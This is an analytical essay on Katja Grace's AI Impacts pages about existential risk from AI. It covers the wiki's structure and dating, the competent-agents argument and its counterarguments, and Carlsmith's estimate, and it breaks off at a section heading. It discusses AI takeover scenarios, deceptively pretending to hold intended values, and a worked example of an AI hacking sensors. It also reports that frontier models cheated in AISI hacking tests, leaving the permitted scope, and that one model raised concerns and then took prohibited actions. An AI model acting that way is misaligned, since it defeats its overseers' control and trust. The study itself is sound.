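# Katja Grace's AI Impacts pages on the arguments for existential risk from AI

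## What the pages are and how they are built

AI Impacts is a small research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. It is best known for a series of surveys of machine learning researchers about when they expect advanced AI and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be. AI Impacts counted 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey. Katja Grace became the group's lead researcher in 2022, when she traded some duties with the colleague who took over as director. According to the group's end-of-year update (Stewart and Grace, 2022), she kept a veto over his decisions about running the organisation.

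The group also keeps a public wiki, part of which covers arguments that AI poses an existential risk, or x-risk. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes under this term both human extinction and a future in which people survive but have drastically less influence over what happens in the long run.

Arguments for existential risk from AI were common long before the wiki existed, but they were scattered over books, blog posts and private conversations, and two people who both found "the argument" convincing did not always have the same one in mind. Grace's pages are meant to set out a definite version of each argument as numbered premises, so that readers who doubt the conclusion can find the premise they think is wrong. The main page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, presents what it describes as a strong form of the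 argument, built from what people generally seem to mean by it. Because this is a reconstruction, a proponent can always answer a criticism of some premise by saying they never relied on it.

### The template

The main page opens with a notice that it is incomplete, a short summary, and the verdict that the argument "appears to be suggestive but not watertight". It then lists two assumptions. The first is that humanity will at some point build superhuman AI, meaning AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and substantially better at some. The second is that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the risk. Grace leaves such efforts out because the argument is supposed to help people decide whether to make them, not because she thinks they are unlikely.

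Three premises follow under Roman numerals: roughly, that some of these systems will pursue goals, that the goals will be terrible by human standards, and that the systems will be able to achieve them. Each premise has its own numbered list of reasons, so a critic can reject one reason without rejecting the others. A conclusion then combines the premises. The authors admit that they do not know how likely the premises are, and they give no probability for any of them.

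The second half of the page lists seven counterarguments and open questions, explains in a paragraph why the argument would matter if it succeeded, and quotes people who have made it elsewhere. Two of the seven counterarguments are tagged with the exact clause they dispute. Readers have to work out what the other five address from their content, and a couple of those concern the argument as a whole. So although the numbering makes it possible to check the argument premise by premise, the page does this only in part.

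The quotations come from four well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whom the page lists as people who "probably" endorse the argument. Co-author Nathan Young says in a footnote that he is on average 80% confident that they would endorse this use of their words. At that rate, one should expect about one of the four to object, and the footnote asks anyone who does to contact Grace.

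Grace did not start with the full template. The September 2021 version of the older page on the argument from large impacts has numbered steps, a list of counterarguments and a section on discussion elsewhere. It has no verdict or separate assumptions, and it does not list reasons under each step.

### The tree and the status labels

The top page in the hierarchy, AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, concludes that the balance of evidence points to a substantial risk, but that no argument known to the group is conclusive. Below this conclusion, Grace sorts the arguments by the kind of disaster they predict. In the scenario with the most supporting arguments, AI agents with bad goals take control of the future. In another, AI gives disproportionate power to people whose aims most others would reject, such as terrorist groups, which can currently draw on very little talent.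 Other scenarios involve accidents with powerful new technologies and destructive competition that AI intensifies.

Two items are separate from the scenarios because neither points to a particular story. The first is expert opinion. In a large AI Impacts survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, depending on how the question was framed. The second, which has its own page, is the size of the impact that AI is likely to have.

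Grace warns that these arguments are not straightforwardly independent evidence, since several may be different ways of thinking about the same situation. Counting them could therefore be misleading. Four arguments that humans could lose control to AI could all express the same worry, in which case the fourth would add very little to the first.

From the top question, a reader can move to the question of whether malign AI agents will control the future, then to the competent-agents argument, and then to AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, which covers only the argument's first premise. That page links to still narrower questions, such as how large the economic incentives for agentic AI are. In principle, readers could trace a disagreement down the tree to a question that someone could study.

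In practice, the lower-level pages soon add little new material. The page on whether advanced AI will be agentic largely repeats the three reasons that the argument page gives for the same premise. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* duplicates long stretches of the top page. The top page ends with the conclusion that "this scenario" seems plausible, although it has just discussed four scenarios. That sentence presumably came from a scenario page during a reorganisation.

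The most useful feature of the tree is the line headed "apparent status" beneath each argument in the scenario of malign agents, which gives AI Impacts' opinion of that argument. The *Scenario* page on malign agents rates the competent-agents argument highest, saying it seems "the most suggestive argument, though not watertight". The group finds the argument plausible on its face and does not base its reservation on any particular flaw. Its reason is that the destruction of everything is so improbable that an argument for it has to meet a high standard of proof.

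AI Impacts gives a lower rating, "somewhat suggestive", to the argument from the "most intelligent species". The argument is that humans control the world mainly because they have better cognitive abilities than other animals, so they should expect to lose control if something with still better abilities appears. AI Impacts adds that the argument does not appear to be valid, because more intelligent animals are not generally more dominant. Its June 2024 list gives the example of insects, which live everywhere and are not very intelligent.

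In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The complaint about animals bears on validity because, even if intelligence did put humans on top, it would not follow that greater intelligence always puts its owner on top. The argument needs that general rule as an extra premise, and insects are evidence against it. The label leaves open that it may be possible to construct a valid version. Anyone who tries will probably have to specify which abilities confer control, because "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. It includes arithmetic, which calculators do better than any human without controlling anyone.

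The group labels two more arguments in the scenario. The first is that humans will lose control because AI will be so much faster and more competent that it ends up making most decisions. The group calls this suggestive but invalid as stated, since people do not generally become powerless by owning software far superior to them. The second is that events will move too fast for humans to steer. The group calls this "heuristically suggestive", but notes that the same reasoning supports worry about a wide range of technologies, and adds that this may be correct.

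These labels each combine a judgement of whether the conclusion follows with a judgement of how far the argument should move an initially sceptical reader. They would be easier to use if they gave these separately. They also include no probabilities. The group summarises the whole scenario as "plausible but not guaranteed", which someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 60% could both accept. The group concedes that the likelihood depends strongly on how probable one thought it, before hearing any argument, that any given risk could destroy the world.

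The labels may have been temporary. The June 2024 list omits them and instead puts a few key counterarguments under most of the arguments, so readers have to grade the arguments themselves.

### Dates, names and authors

The large-impacts page, the older of the two main pages, dates from late September 2021. Its name comes from Richard Ngo, who had separated several arguments for the importance of AI safety in a 2019 blog post. When the page first appeared, AI Impacts published its research as ordinary web pages, which it revised as it learned more. In December 2022 Harlan Stewart and Grace announced that a wiki would replace these pages, explaining that they had always worked somewhat like a wiki. AI Impacts (2023) reported in its newsletter for January to March 2023 that it had moved all its research pages to the wiki. Outsiders can read the source of a wiki page but cannot change it, and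 the edits in the recent log come from three members of staff, Grace, Young and Stewart.

The best estimate is that the competent-agents page appeared in early 2023, though no surviving date shows exactly when. On 22 December 2022, Stewart and Grace still listed "Arguments for AI being an existential risk" as work in progress. The parent page of the competent-agents page existed by 12 February 2023, when AI Impacts recorded an edit to it. The newsletter for that quarter contains the earliest dated mention of the competent-agents page by name and describes the cluster around it as partially complete. However, a preview of the wiki was already open to readers in December 2022 and may have held a draft.

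That places the page after Grace's essay on the weaknesses of the same argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). The essay is dated 31 August 2022, but the AI Impacts archive lists it under October (AI Impacts, 2022). The essay already contains the wiki page's three-part outline, much of it in the same words. Its first premise concerns "any given system", whereas the wiki page's premise is only that at least some systems will be goal-directed. The wiki page looks like a later and more cautious draft.

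Ideas could have passed in both directions between the essay and unpublished notes for the wiki, so the page may not come from the essay alone. Grace describes the essay as a way to try out arguments "on the way to making pages", so she had the pages in mind when she wrote it. Some related pages were also already public. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), for example, came out on 6 August, more than three weeks before the date on the essay.

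The main page's name has also changed. The early 2023 newsletter used "competent malign agents". A version that AI Impacts last edited on 26 September 2023 is titled *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, though its web address still has "competent". The tree used "competent malign agents" in mid-July 2024. A month later, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a blog post that reproduces the wiki's new list of arguments, used "competent non-aligned agents", and the page has kept that name. The change is probably an improvement, because "malign" suggests ill will and the argument requires only that a system's preferred outcomes be terrible for people.

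The text changed much less than the title. The premises and the seven counterarguments are nearly the same in the 2023 version and the current one. The main addition is the set of quotations from proponents. The citation now names Young and Josh Hart as co-authors, with Grace as primary author, and the page has moved under the list of arguments in the page tree. Grace's last recorded edit, on 26 September 2024, split one sentence about the assumption of inaction into two.

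In May 2026 the wiki's change log showed no later edit to any of the argument pages, but the notices at the top of the pages remain. The main page is labelled "incomplete, under active work and may be updated soon", the same wording that headed the large-impacts page in 2021. The top page of the tree carries a warning that it "may currently be incoherent or inaccurate". The pages are best read as drafts that nobody is working on.

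### Reception

The pages have drawn very little public comment. Grace's critics mostly responded to the 2022 essay, a self-contained post that was easier to answer than a tree of unfinished reference pages. When Stewart and Grace's *December 2022 updates and fundraising* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, a reader from the prediction market Manifold was interested in the move to a wiki, but mainly in which software to use.

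The closest thing to a response to the pages' content is the discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the same forum, which is more about the list than the detailed pages behind it. One reader was surprised that expert opinion ranked as the least compelling of the ten arguments. Another replied that AI experts have a poor record on the subject, and pointed to AI Impacts' own surveys, where slightly rewording a question shifts the predicted dates by 20 years.

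## The argument from competent malign agents

The argument that AI Impacts rates highest assumes that humanity builds superhuman AI and that nobody takes further special action against the risk, so it is about what happens by default. To turn it into a forecast, one would also need to know how likely superhuman AI is and how much people will do about the danger.

### The premises and their reasons

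Premise I is that at least some superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. AI Impacts calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. A system can qualify without aiming at one particular outcome or having consistent preferences. Humans qualify, even though many people faced with the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between lotteries, choose in a way that no consistent weighing of the outcomes would justify.

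The first reason for expecting such systems is economic. The owner of a goal-directed system can give it an objective and leave it to work out the steps, whereas a tool needs a person to decide what to ask of it. In the 2022 essay, Grace describes the owner's gain as the automation of high-level strategy. The wiki adds that goal-directed systems will probably seem necessary more often than they are, so developers may build some they don't need. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* says in its only sentence that such systems will probably often be commercially desirable, but it doesn't estimate how strong the incentive is.

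The second reason is that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even if nobody intends it. The third comes from coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences has reason to become more like a utility maximiser, an agent that gives each outcome a fixed score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. An agent that noticed this would want to make its preferences consistent. AI Impacts' *Agency* concludes that there is probably some pressure of this kind on anything that has preferences. This third reason applies only to systems that are already somewhat goal-directed, so it cannot stand alone.

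Premise II is that the outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts supports it with three difficulties:

1. Useful goals that are also safe are hard to find. Nobody can fully describe what any person or group wants, and a goal that differs from human goals is likely to conflict with them.
2. Useful goals that are dangerous are easy to find. A system whose only objective was to increase a company's revenue might serve the company well for a time, while it amassed power and obeyed only the laws that were still too expensive to break.
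3. Even with a good goal in hand, nobody knows how to give it to a powerful system, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that training will produce a different one.

The conflict in the first item comes from convergent instrumental goals, which are aims, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any final goal. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are competing for energy.

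Much of the premise rests on this point, because failing to give a system the intended goal is a catastrophe only if most of the goals it might have instead are catastrophic. The essay also supported the premise with the idea that human value is "fragile", so that even a near miss would produce a nearly worthless future. The wiki page drops this idea and relies on convergent goals alone. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguments of this type need a strong version of the convergence claim, and the leading defences do not establish it. Even if power is useful for most goals, systems may not pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity.

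AI Impacts also argues that even if developers could choose goals freely, different developers would choose different goals, and the systems that did best in competition would spread. Safer systems may well be more expensive or less profitable, in which case competition would favour less safe ones.

Premise III is that a bad future is very likely if most of the superhuman systems have bad goals. This could happen quickly or gradually, and the premise requires only one of these. In the quick version, a single system destroys humanity because people oppose its goals and might get in its way. The system may already be intelligent enough to design very powerful technologies, or it may become so by repeatedly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion". If some highly destructive technology is only just beyond human reach, the system would not need to be vastly more capable than humanity.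 In the gradual version, AI systems gain more power and resources than people do, on average, because they are more intelligent, and eventually they control the future. The premise also covers a struggle that ends in a future nobody wanted, including the AI systems.

### Does the conclusion follow?

As written, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. If some superhuman systems are goal-directed (premise I) and those systems have bad goals (premise II), then some superhuman systems probably have bad goals. But premise III applies only if most of them do. Suppose 50 of a thousand superhuman systems are goal-directed, and all 50 have terrible goals. The first two premises are then true, but the other 950 systems have no goals, so premise III does not apply and nothing follows about the future. The 2023 AI Impacts version already had the same mismatch between "some" and "most".

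The essay comes closer to a valid argument. Grace writes there that "any given system" is likely to be goal-directed, and that the future will very likely be bad if most *goal-directed* systems have bad goals. In the example, all 50 goal-directed systems have bad goals, so premise III now applies. But the premise is also much bolder, because it implies that 50 systems would take the future from humanity even though people had 950 other superhuman systems to help them resist. The essay's first premise makes this easier to believe. If any given system has an 80% chance of being goal-directed, one should expect about 800 such systems in the thousand, not 50. But this makes premise I harder to accept, because someone who expects most advanced AI to be tools can agree with the wiki's version but has to reject the essay's.

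There may be other ways to repair the wiki's version. If a single system could destroy humanity quickly, the number of harmless systems would matter much less, and "some" might be enough. In the gradual version, the proportions matter a great deal, and a defender would probably have to argue that competition turns a minority of badly motivated systems into a majority. The page's discussion of premise II contains points that could support that argument, but the page does not use them that way.

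The uncertainty in the premises also accumulates. They are qualified with "likely", "probably" and "very likely", and the conclusion is that an extinction-level bad future is likely too. But three steps that each have a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before, have only a 34% chance of all being true. AI Impacts is more careful in the closing remarks, where it claims only that the conclusion has "non-negligible probability". It is more careful still in a short version of the argument on the top page of the tree. There it refers to the "aggregate goals" of the systems, which avoids having to count them, and concludes that there is "some chance" of a bad future. The premises can support this weaker conclusion.

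### A question of quantities

The first counterargument on the page is that the argument's success is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". It depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals are from human ones, how much more intelligent it is than humans, how easily it can cause destruction, and how goal-directed a system has to be before it is dangerous.

An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose AI does 10% of the world's cognitive work, and goal-directed systems do 30% of that. They spend 5% of their effort on their own goals instead of their assigned tasks, and 10% of that effort goes into gaining power. This power-seeking makes up 0.015% of the world's cognitive work, which people could probably contain. If the four figures are instead 90%, 80%, 20% and 50%, the share is 7.2%, nearly 500 times as much. The first two premises hold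 in both cases, because some systems are goal-directed and have bad goals. Nobody knows how large a share would be enough for a takeover.

One reply is that these quantities will not stay small. Grace accepts that if people keep building hardware, AI systems will presumably do most of the world's cognitive work eventually. On this view, low figures now mean only that the danger will come later. But a delay could still be valuable, because people would first gain experience containing less capable systems.

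Another reply is to estimate the quantities, or at least the probabilities that depend on them. AI Impacts does not do this, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does so for a closely related argument. That argument is about AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or political strategy. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

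| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
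| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but it depends heavily on the inputs. If both of the 40% figures were 80%, the product would be about 21%. If both were 20%, it would be 1.3%. Reasonable people could hold any of these views. Carlsmith got a range of roughly 1% to 40% by trying low and high values throughout, and reported that even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on mood. In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

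These numbers do not apply directly to the wiki's argument, which takes superhuman AI for granted. Setting the first premise to 100% raises the product to 7.9%. The original 65% was a forecast from 2021, and most people would probably choose a higher figure now. Carlsmith's estimates for the later premises also allow for warning shots, meaning earlier and smaller failures that prompt people to respond, so the risk without any special response should be higher still.

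There is also some reason to distrust the method. People may treat the premises as more independent than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have turned out true. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the product down. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith checked the estimate by regrouping the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

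### Corporations

The page's final counterargument is that the reasoning also seems to apply to groups of humans such as corporations, and that someone needs to explain why those are not an existential risk. In the essay, Grace copies out the full argument, substituting corporations for AI systems.

Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Its goals will probably be terrible, because nobody has a usable way to direct it towards human goals. A corporation that only maximises revenue may do well for a while before it harms society. This step is almost unchanged from the AI version, which already used a company's revenue as its example. Finally, corporations can do things far beyond the ability of any individual, so they will achieve their goals. A couple of the reasons, such as the one about machine learning, do not apply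 to corporations, but Grace does not think the argument depends on them.

Few people would accept the conclusion. Corporations cause problems, but their goals overlap enough with human interests that many people are broadly glad they exist. So either the original argument is also wrong, or AI differs from corporations in some way the argument leaves out.

The obvious difference is that corporations are made of humans. They do better than individuals at some things, especially work that many people can do in parallel, but Carlsmith points out that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them. Grace anticipates this answer, along with the suggestions that corporations are not intelligent enough or not coherent enough. She responds that the original argument should then mention whichever of these features makes the difference. This seems right. One could add a premise that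 the AI systems can carry out their plans without willing human staff. But that would narrow the argument, because an AI system that relies on people to maintain its computers and sign its contracts resembles a corporation in this respect.

Another reply accepts that corporations are an existential risk, because they are driving AI development. If AI destroys humanity, corporations whose interests diverged from everyone else's will have helped cause it. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection. Corporations pursued their own goals for centuries before they had AI, and humanity survived. The argument, when applied to corporations, still does not explain why.

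*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with corporations because the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, which are governments. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people, although none has ruled everyone or lasted forever. The reply leaves open whether this record supports or undermines the argument for AI risk.

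It also suggests that some corporations might keep nuclear weapons if governments allowed it. This seems the more important point, because if corporations are fairly safe partly due to government restraint, the corporations' record is poor evidence about AI systems that have become stronger than any government.

### The rarity of extinction

The remaining objection would apply even if nobody could find a fault in the premises. The wiki calls the argument "not watertight" because an event as improbable as extinction needs a high standard of proof. On the top page of the tree, AI Impacts adds that many people find extinction from uncontrolled AI absurd, which may be a reason to start from an even lower probability. The reasoning about AI risk is also not rigorous, and nobody has tested this style of reasoning against real outcomes.

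How much this matters depends on how likely someone thought the danger was beforehand. Suppose an argument this persuasive is 20 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who began at 0.01% should move to about 0.2%, while someone who began at 5% should move to about 51%.

It is not clear that the starting probability should be so low. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but much weaker evidence here, because the argument assumes superhuman AI, which humanity has never lived alongside. The scenario's seeming absurd should not count for much either, since people would probably find the effects of a radically new technology hard to believe in advance, whether or not they were coming.

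The complaint about rigour is harder to answer, and Carlsmith shares some of it. Carlsmith says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. The people Carlsmith discusses the subject with most are also heavily selected for being worried about it. The 5% estimate includes an admittedly hazy allowance for both doubts. But Carlsmith does not think they justify giving up on estimates, because anyone who tries to influence the future is already betting on some view of it.

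A low probability would not settle what to do, either, since even 0.2% is a 1 in 500 chance that everyone dies. AI Impacts notes that whether a risk of that size deserves resources depends on how much anyone can do about it and on what other problems need attention.

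## The counterarguments, the 2022 essay and the replies

The wiki page has only a few sentences on each of its seven counterarguments. Grace had argued the same points at much greater length in the 2022 essay, which AI Impacts described as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk". Two concern whether AI systems will be goal-directed, four whether their goals will be bad, and nine whether they could overpower humanity. Grace directs the last, the comparison with corporations, at the whole argument. She calls the weaknesses "gaps" and suspects that other people can fill some of them. After each gap she sketches what the world might look like if that gap mattered, so readers can now compare some of the sketches with what has happened since.

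Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly. But she doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the newsletter *Future Matters*, she put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe at about 7%.

The essay drew more than 100 comments on LessWrong. A moderator promoted it to the site's curated posts despite disagreeing with most of its arguments. Five days after it appeared there, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that most of the gaps either had answers elsewhere or disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument. Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed the essay in a conversation they later allowed to be published.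 Fernandez, who put the chance of catastrophe at 60–70% or more if anyone builds human-level AI, admired parts of it. Erdil was less worried than Grace but thought many of her arguments were poor.

One commenter, who put the risk at about 80%, objected that the sketches are only snapshots, and said readers should ask whether each of those worlds would be permanently safe and, if not, what obstacles remain. This is a fair complaint about several of the sketches, including one in which AI does very little of the world's thinking at first but most of it several decades later. Still, humanity doesn't need to reach permanent safety by any particular date. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%.

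### Goals without zeal

The wiki's first example of a harmless goal-directed system is a horse. Horses want things and do useful work, but they don't try to reorganise the world to get what they want. AI Impacts adds that ordinary horses are plausibly worth much more than horses that zealously optimised for something. The example matters for premise II because most goals are deadly only in a system that takes every effective opportunity to further them.

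Grace points out that nothing physical can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the computation is intractable. A thermostat is very far from one, while a system that kept a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire would be much closer. She places what she calls a weak pseudo-agent somewhere between the two. It reliably promotes an outcome without searching for new ways to reach it or making itself more consistent. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would face no pressure to become more coherent unless some of those rules led it to change itself.

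Buyers may well prefer such systems. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous, it will probably also cause its owner smaller problems, so developers have a reason to stop making systems more goal-directed before the side effects outweigh the benefits. Grace expects them to stop later than would be best for society, since some side effects fall on other people.

She also doubts that coherence arguments guarantee that a system will end up as a maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices the trouble with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so it is no more consistent than before. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones,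 but doesn't know.

Jenner and Treutlein reply that the risk depends on how hard the objective is. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it. Such a system can safely drive a car across town. But a system that achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it, and many of those will involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expect developers to keep moving to harder objectives, partly because of competition. For example, winning an election is harder when the other side also has an AI that places advertisements extremely well.

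The first half of this reply seems right, but a new route need not be dangerous. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find a route, and the one that worked consisted only of mathematics. Preventing all diseases, by contrast, would take laboratories, money and the cooperation of many people. The reply is therefore strongest for objectives that a system can reach only by acting on the world.

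A single zealous system might also be enough to cause a catastrophe. The more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build such a system, and the milder systems would then have to help stop it. That might require long-range planning, and these systems seemed safe because they lacked it.

One of Grace's sketches has already failed. In it, buyers mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. By late 2026, the leading models often work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The wiki's premise I, that at least some advanced systems will be goal-directed, now looks fairly likely to hold. Another sketch has held up better. In that one, AI systems plan and forecast for Walmart, but they behave like someone trying to make the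 company profitable and don't attempt to take over anything. The spread of agents is only weak evidence about how zealously AI systems will pursue goals.

### How close AI values might come to human ones

AI Impacts also objects that people already differ in their goals, and that developers may be able to get an AI's goals within the range of human variation. When van der Merwe and Stafforini asked Grace which gaps mattered most to her own view, she picked this one.

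Grace argues that if an AI's values fall within the human range, a future under its control should be no worse in expectation than one under the control of other people. Incentives can keep a wider range of values in check, as they do with most of the particularly evil people alive today, though she expects this range to be smaller for more capable creatures. Whether an AI's values fall within these ranges then depends on how far training misses its target, and more data should reduce the error. She acknowledges an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, since its real values could be almost anything.

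Grace's best-known example compares human values to human faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, since leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose doesn't look human either, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they write down human values from memory, whereas a system that learns from many examples makes other, smaller mistakes.

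Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI risk, was unimpressed. He wanted to see whether the *most* face-like image a system could find would look human. Image generators are good at producing typical faces, but searching for the image that a face detector scores highest tends to produce bizarre images, because the search finds the detector's errors.

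Some readers answered that nobody uses face generators that way. Setting a generator's random inputs to zero gives its most typical output, which is an ordinary face. Soares's defenders replied that an AI pursuing a goal looks for the best outcome rather than a typical one, just as someone who wants a really good essay doesn't want the most probable essay. Another reader objected that people don't choose plans by how strongly the plans trigger their concepts. A person who wants a good relationship isn't looking for whatever would most excite the part of the brain that recognises one. The disagreement is partly about how future AI systems will make decisions, which the quality of today's generated faces can't settle.

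Jenner and Treutlein concede that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let U be the true utility function and V the one that the AI has learned, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε in any state of the world. Let *a* be the best available state according to U, and *b* the best according to V. Then

U(*b*) ≥ V(*b*) − ε ≥ V(*a*) − ε ≥ U(*a*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the error is at most ε, and the middle step holds because V ranks *b* at least as high as *a*. So an AI that optimises V instead of U loses at most 2ε. If the two functions are never more than 1 point apart on a 100-point scale, the loss is at most 2 points.

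They expect real errors to be different, with the learned function nearly perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others. Suppose V is exactly right in all but one of a million states. In that one, the AI has hacked every sensor so that things look fine, and V gives that state 100 points although it is really worth 0. The average error is only 0.0001 points. But if the best honest state is worth 95, an AI that maximises V will hack the sensors and lose all 95. The bound still holds, but it is useless because ε is now 100.

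More data may not help, because the people who supply the feedback can't see the hacking either. Fernandez thought this was the main weakness in the comparison with faces, because people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but not whether a plan is good. Erdil added that one bad picture in a million does almost no harm, whereas one bad decision by a powerful system could be a catastrophe.

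There is now some evidence about a mild form of the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked how often AI models cheated in its tests of hacking ability, either by leaving the permitted scope or by doing something the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions may have missed some cases. All five frontier models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reported that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The US standards agency NIST has also confirmed cases in which agents solved test tasks using information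 they weren't supposed to have.

These results don't fit Grace's sketch of a world where "we basically get what we trained for". But they are far from a takeover, since the agents mostly took shortcuts to objectives that people had given them. AISI warns that even if the rate stays constant, the harm could grow as models become more capable. For premise II, the worst cases matter much more than the average, and they are the hardest to test.

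### Humans with AI tools

Premise III may compare AI systems with the wrong opponent. AI Impacts notes that by the time there are superhuman agents, people will have other advanced AI to help them. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art, which would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022.

Grace allows that agents would keep some advantages over tools. It may be impossible to train an equivalent tool without producing an agent, and an agent can consider the final goal at every step. Using one's own mind is also smoother than using a tool, but this matters mainly for small, quick tasks. People good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can use a calculator for a large financial decision.

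Grace adds that AI agents have a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody can verify their values. Even a perfectly well-meaning system is less useful if its employer has to worry about it. She therefore imagines agents handling fast-moving situations while people with tools do most large, important work, including advanced science.

The obvious reply is that people will slow the team down. If the human share of a project takes a tenth of the total time, even infinitely fast tools can make the project at most ten times faster. An agent that doesn't need the human has no such limit. Employers' distrust would also matter less if AI systems could start their own companies and deal mainly with each other. Human involvement doesn't guarantee safety either. If an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein treat the people and the AI as one goal-directed system,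 to which their argument still applies.

Mathematics offers an early test of whether people with tools will remain competitive in advanced science, though one problem can't settle the question. Hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress with Levent Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. People were evidently still near the forefront of research on the problem, although OpenAI announced a solution.

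### Headroom

Even a very capable AI can't do much better than people at a task that people already do nearly perfectly. AI Impacts gives the examples of tic-tac-toe and forks. Most of a fork's value comes from its prongs and handle, so if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no designer will make one twice as good.

Grace adds that complex tasks can lack headroom too. The weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can. She expects more headroom where thinking speed is the bottleneck or where human methods are very inefficient, as they were for arithmetic before calculators. In contests, a better player can keep winning, but if both sides improve, both may end up no better off. She imagines, for example, superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence lawyers, with very little changing as a result. She guesses that there is a lot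 of headroom overall.

Jenner and Treutlein reply that the argument requires only some valuable tasks with enough room for improvement that companies keep building more capable systems. It also requires AI to become better at taking over than people are at preventing it. Soares points to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, as evidence that intelligence could unlock great powers. Ribosomes show that very powerful machinery is physically possible, but not how much thinking or how many experiments it would take to design something comparable.

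The Navier–Stokes solution is good evidence of headroom in mathematics, since people had failed at the problem for decades. It is also consistent with Grace's sketch, which includes a brief golden age of science that is "lightning fast" only where thinking was the main bottleneck. It is much weaker evidence of headroom in politics or military strategy. A computer can check a proof, and OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes results into Lean, a language made for that purpose. Nobody can check a plan for seizing power in this way, and the people it targets will try to defeat it. Headroom in these areas, which matters most for premise III, is still unmeasured.

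### Intelligence and shared culture

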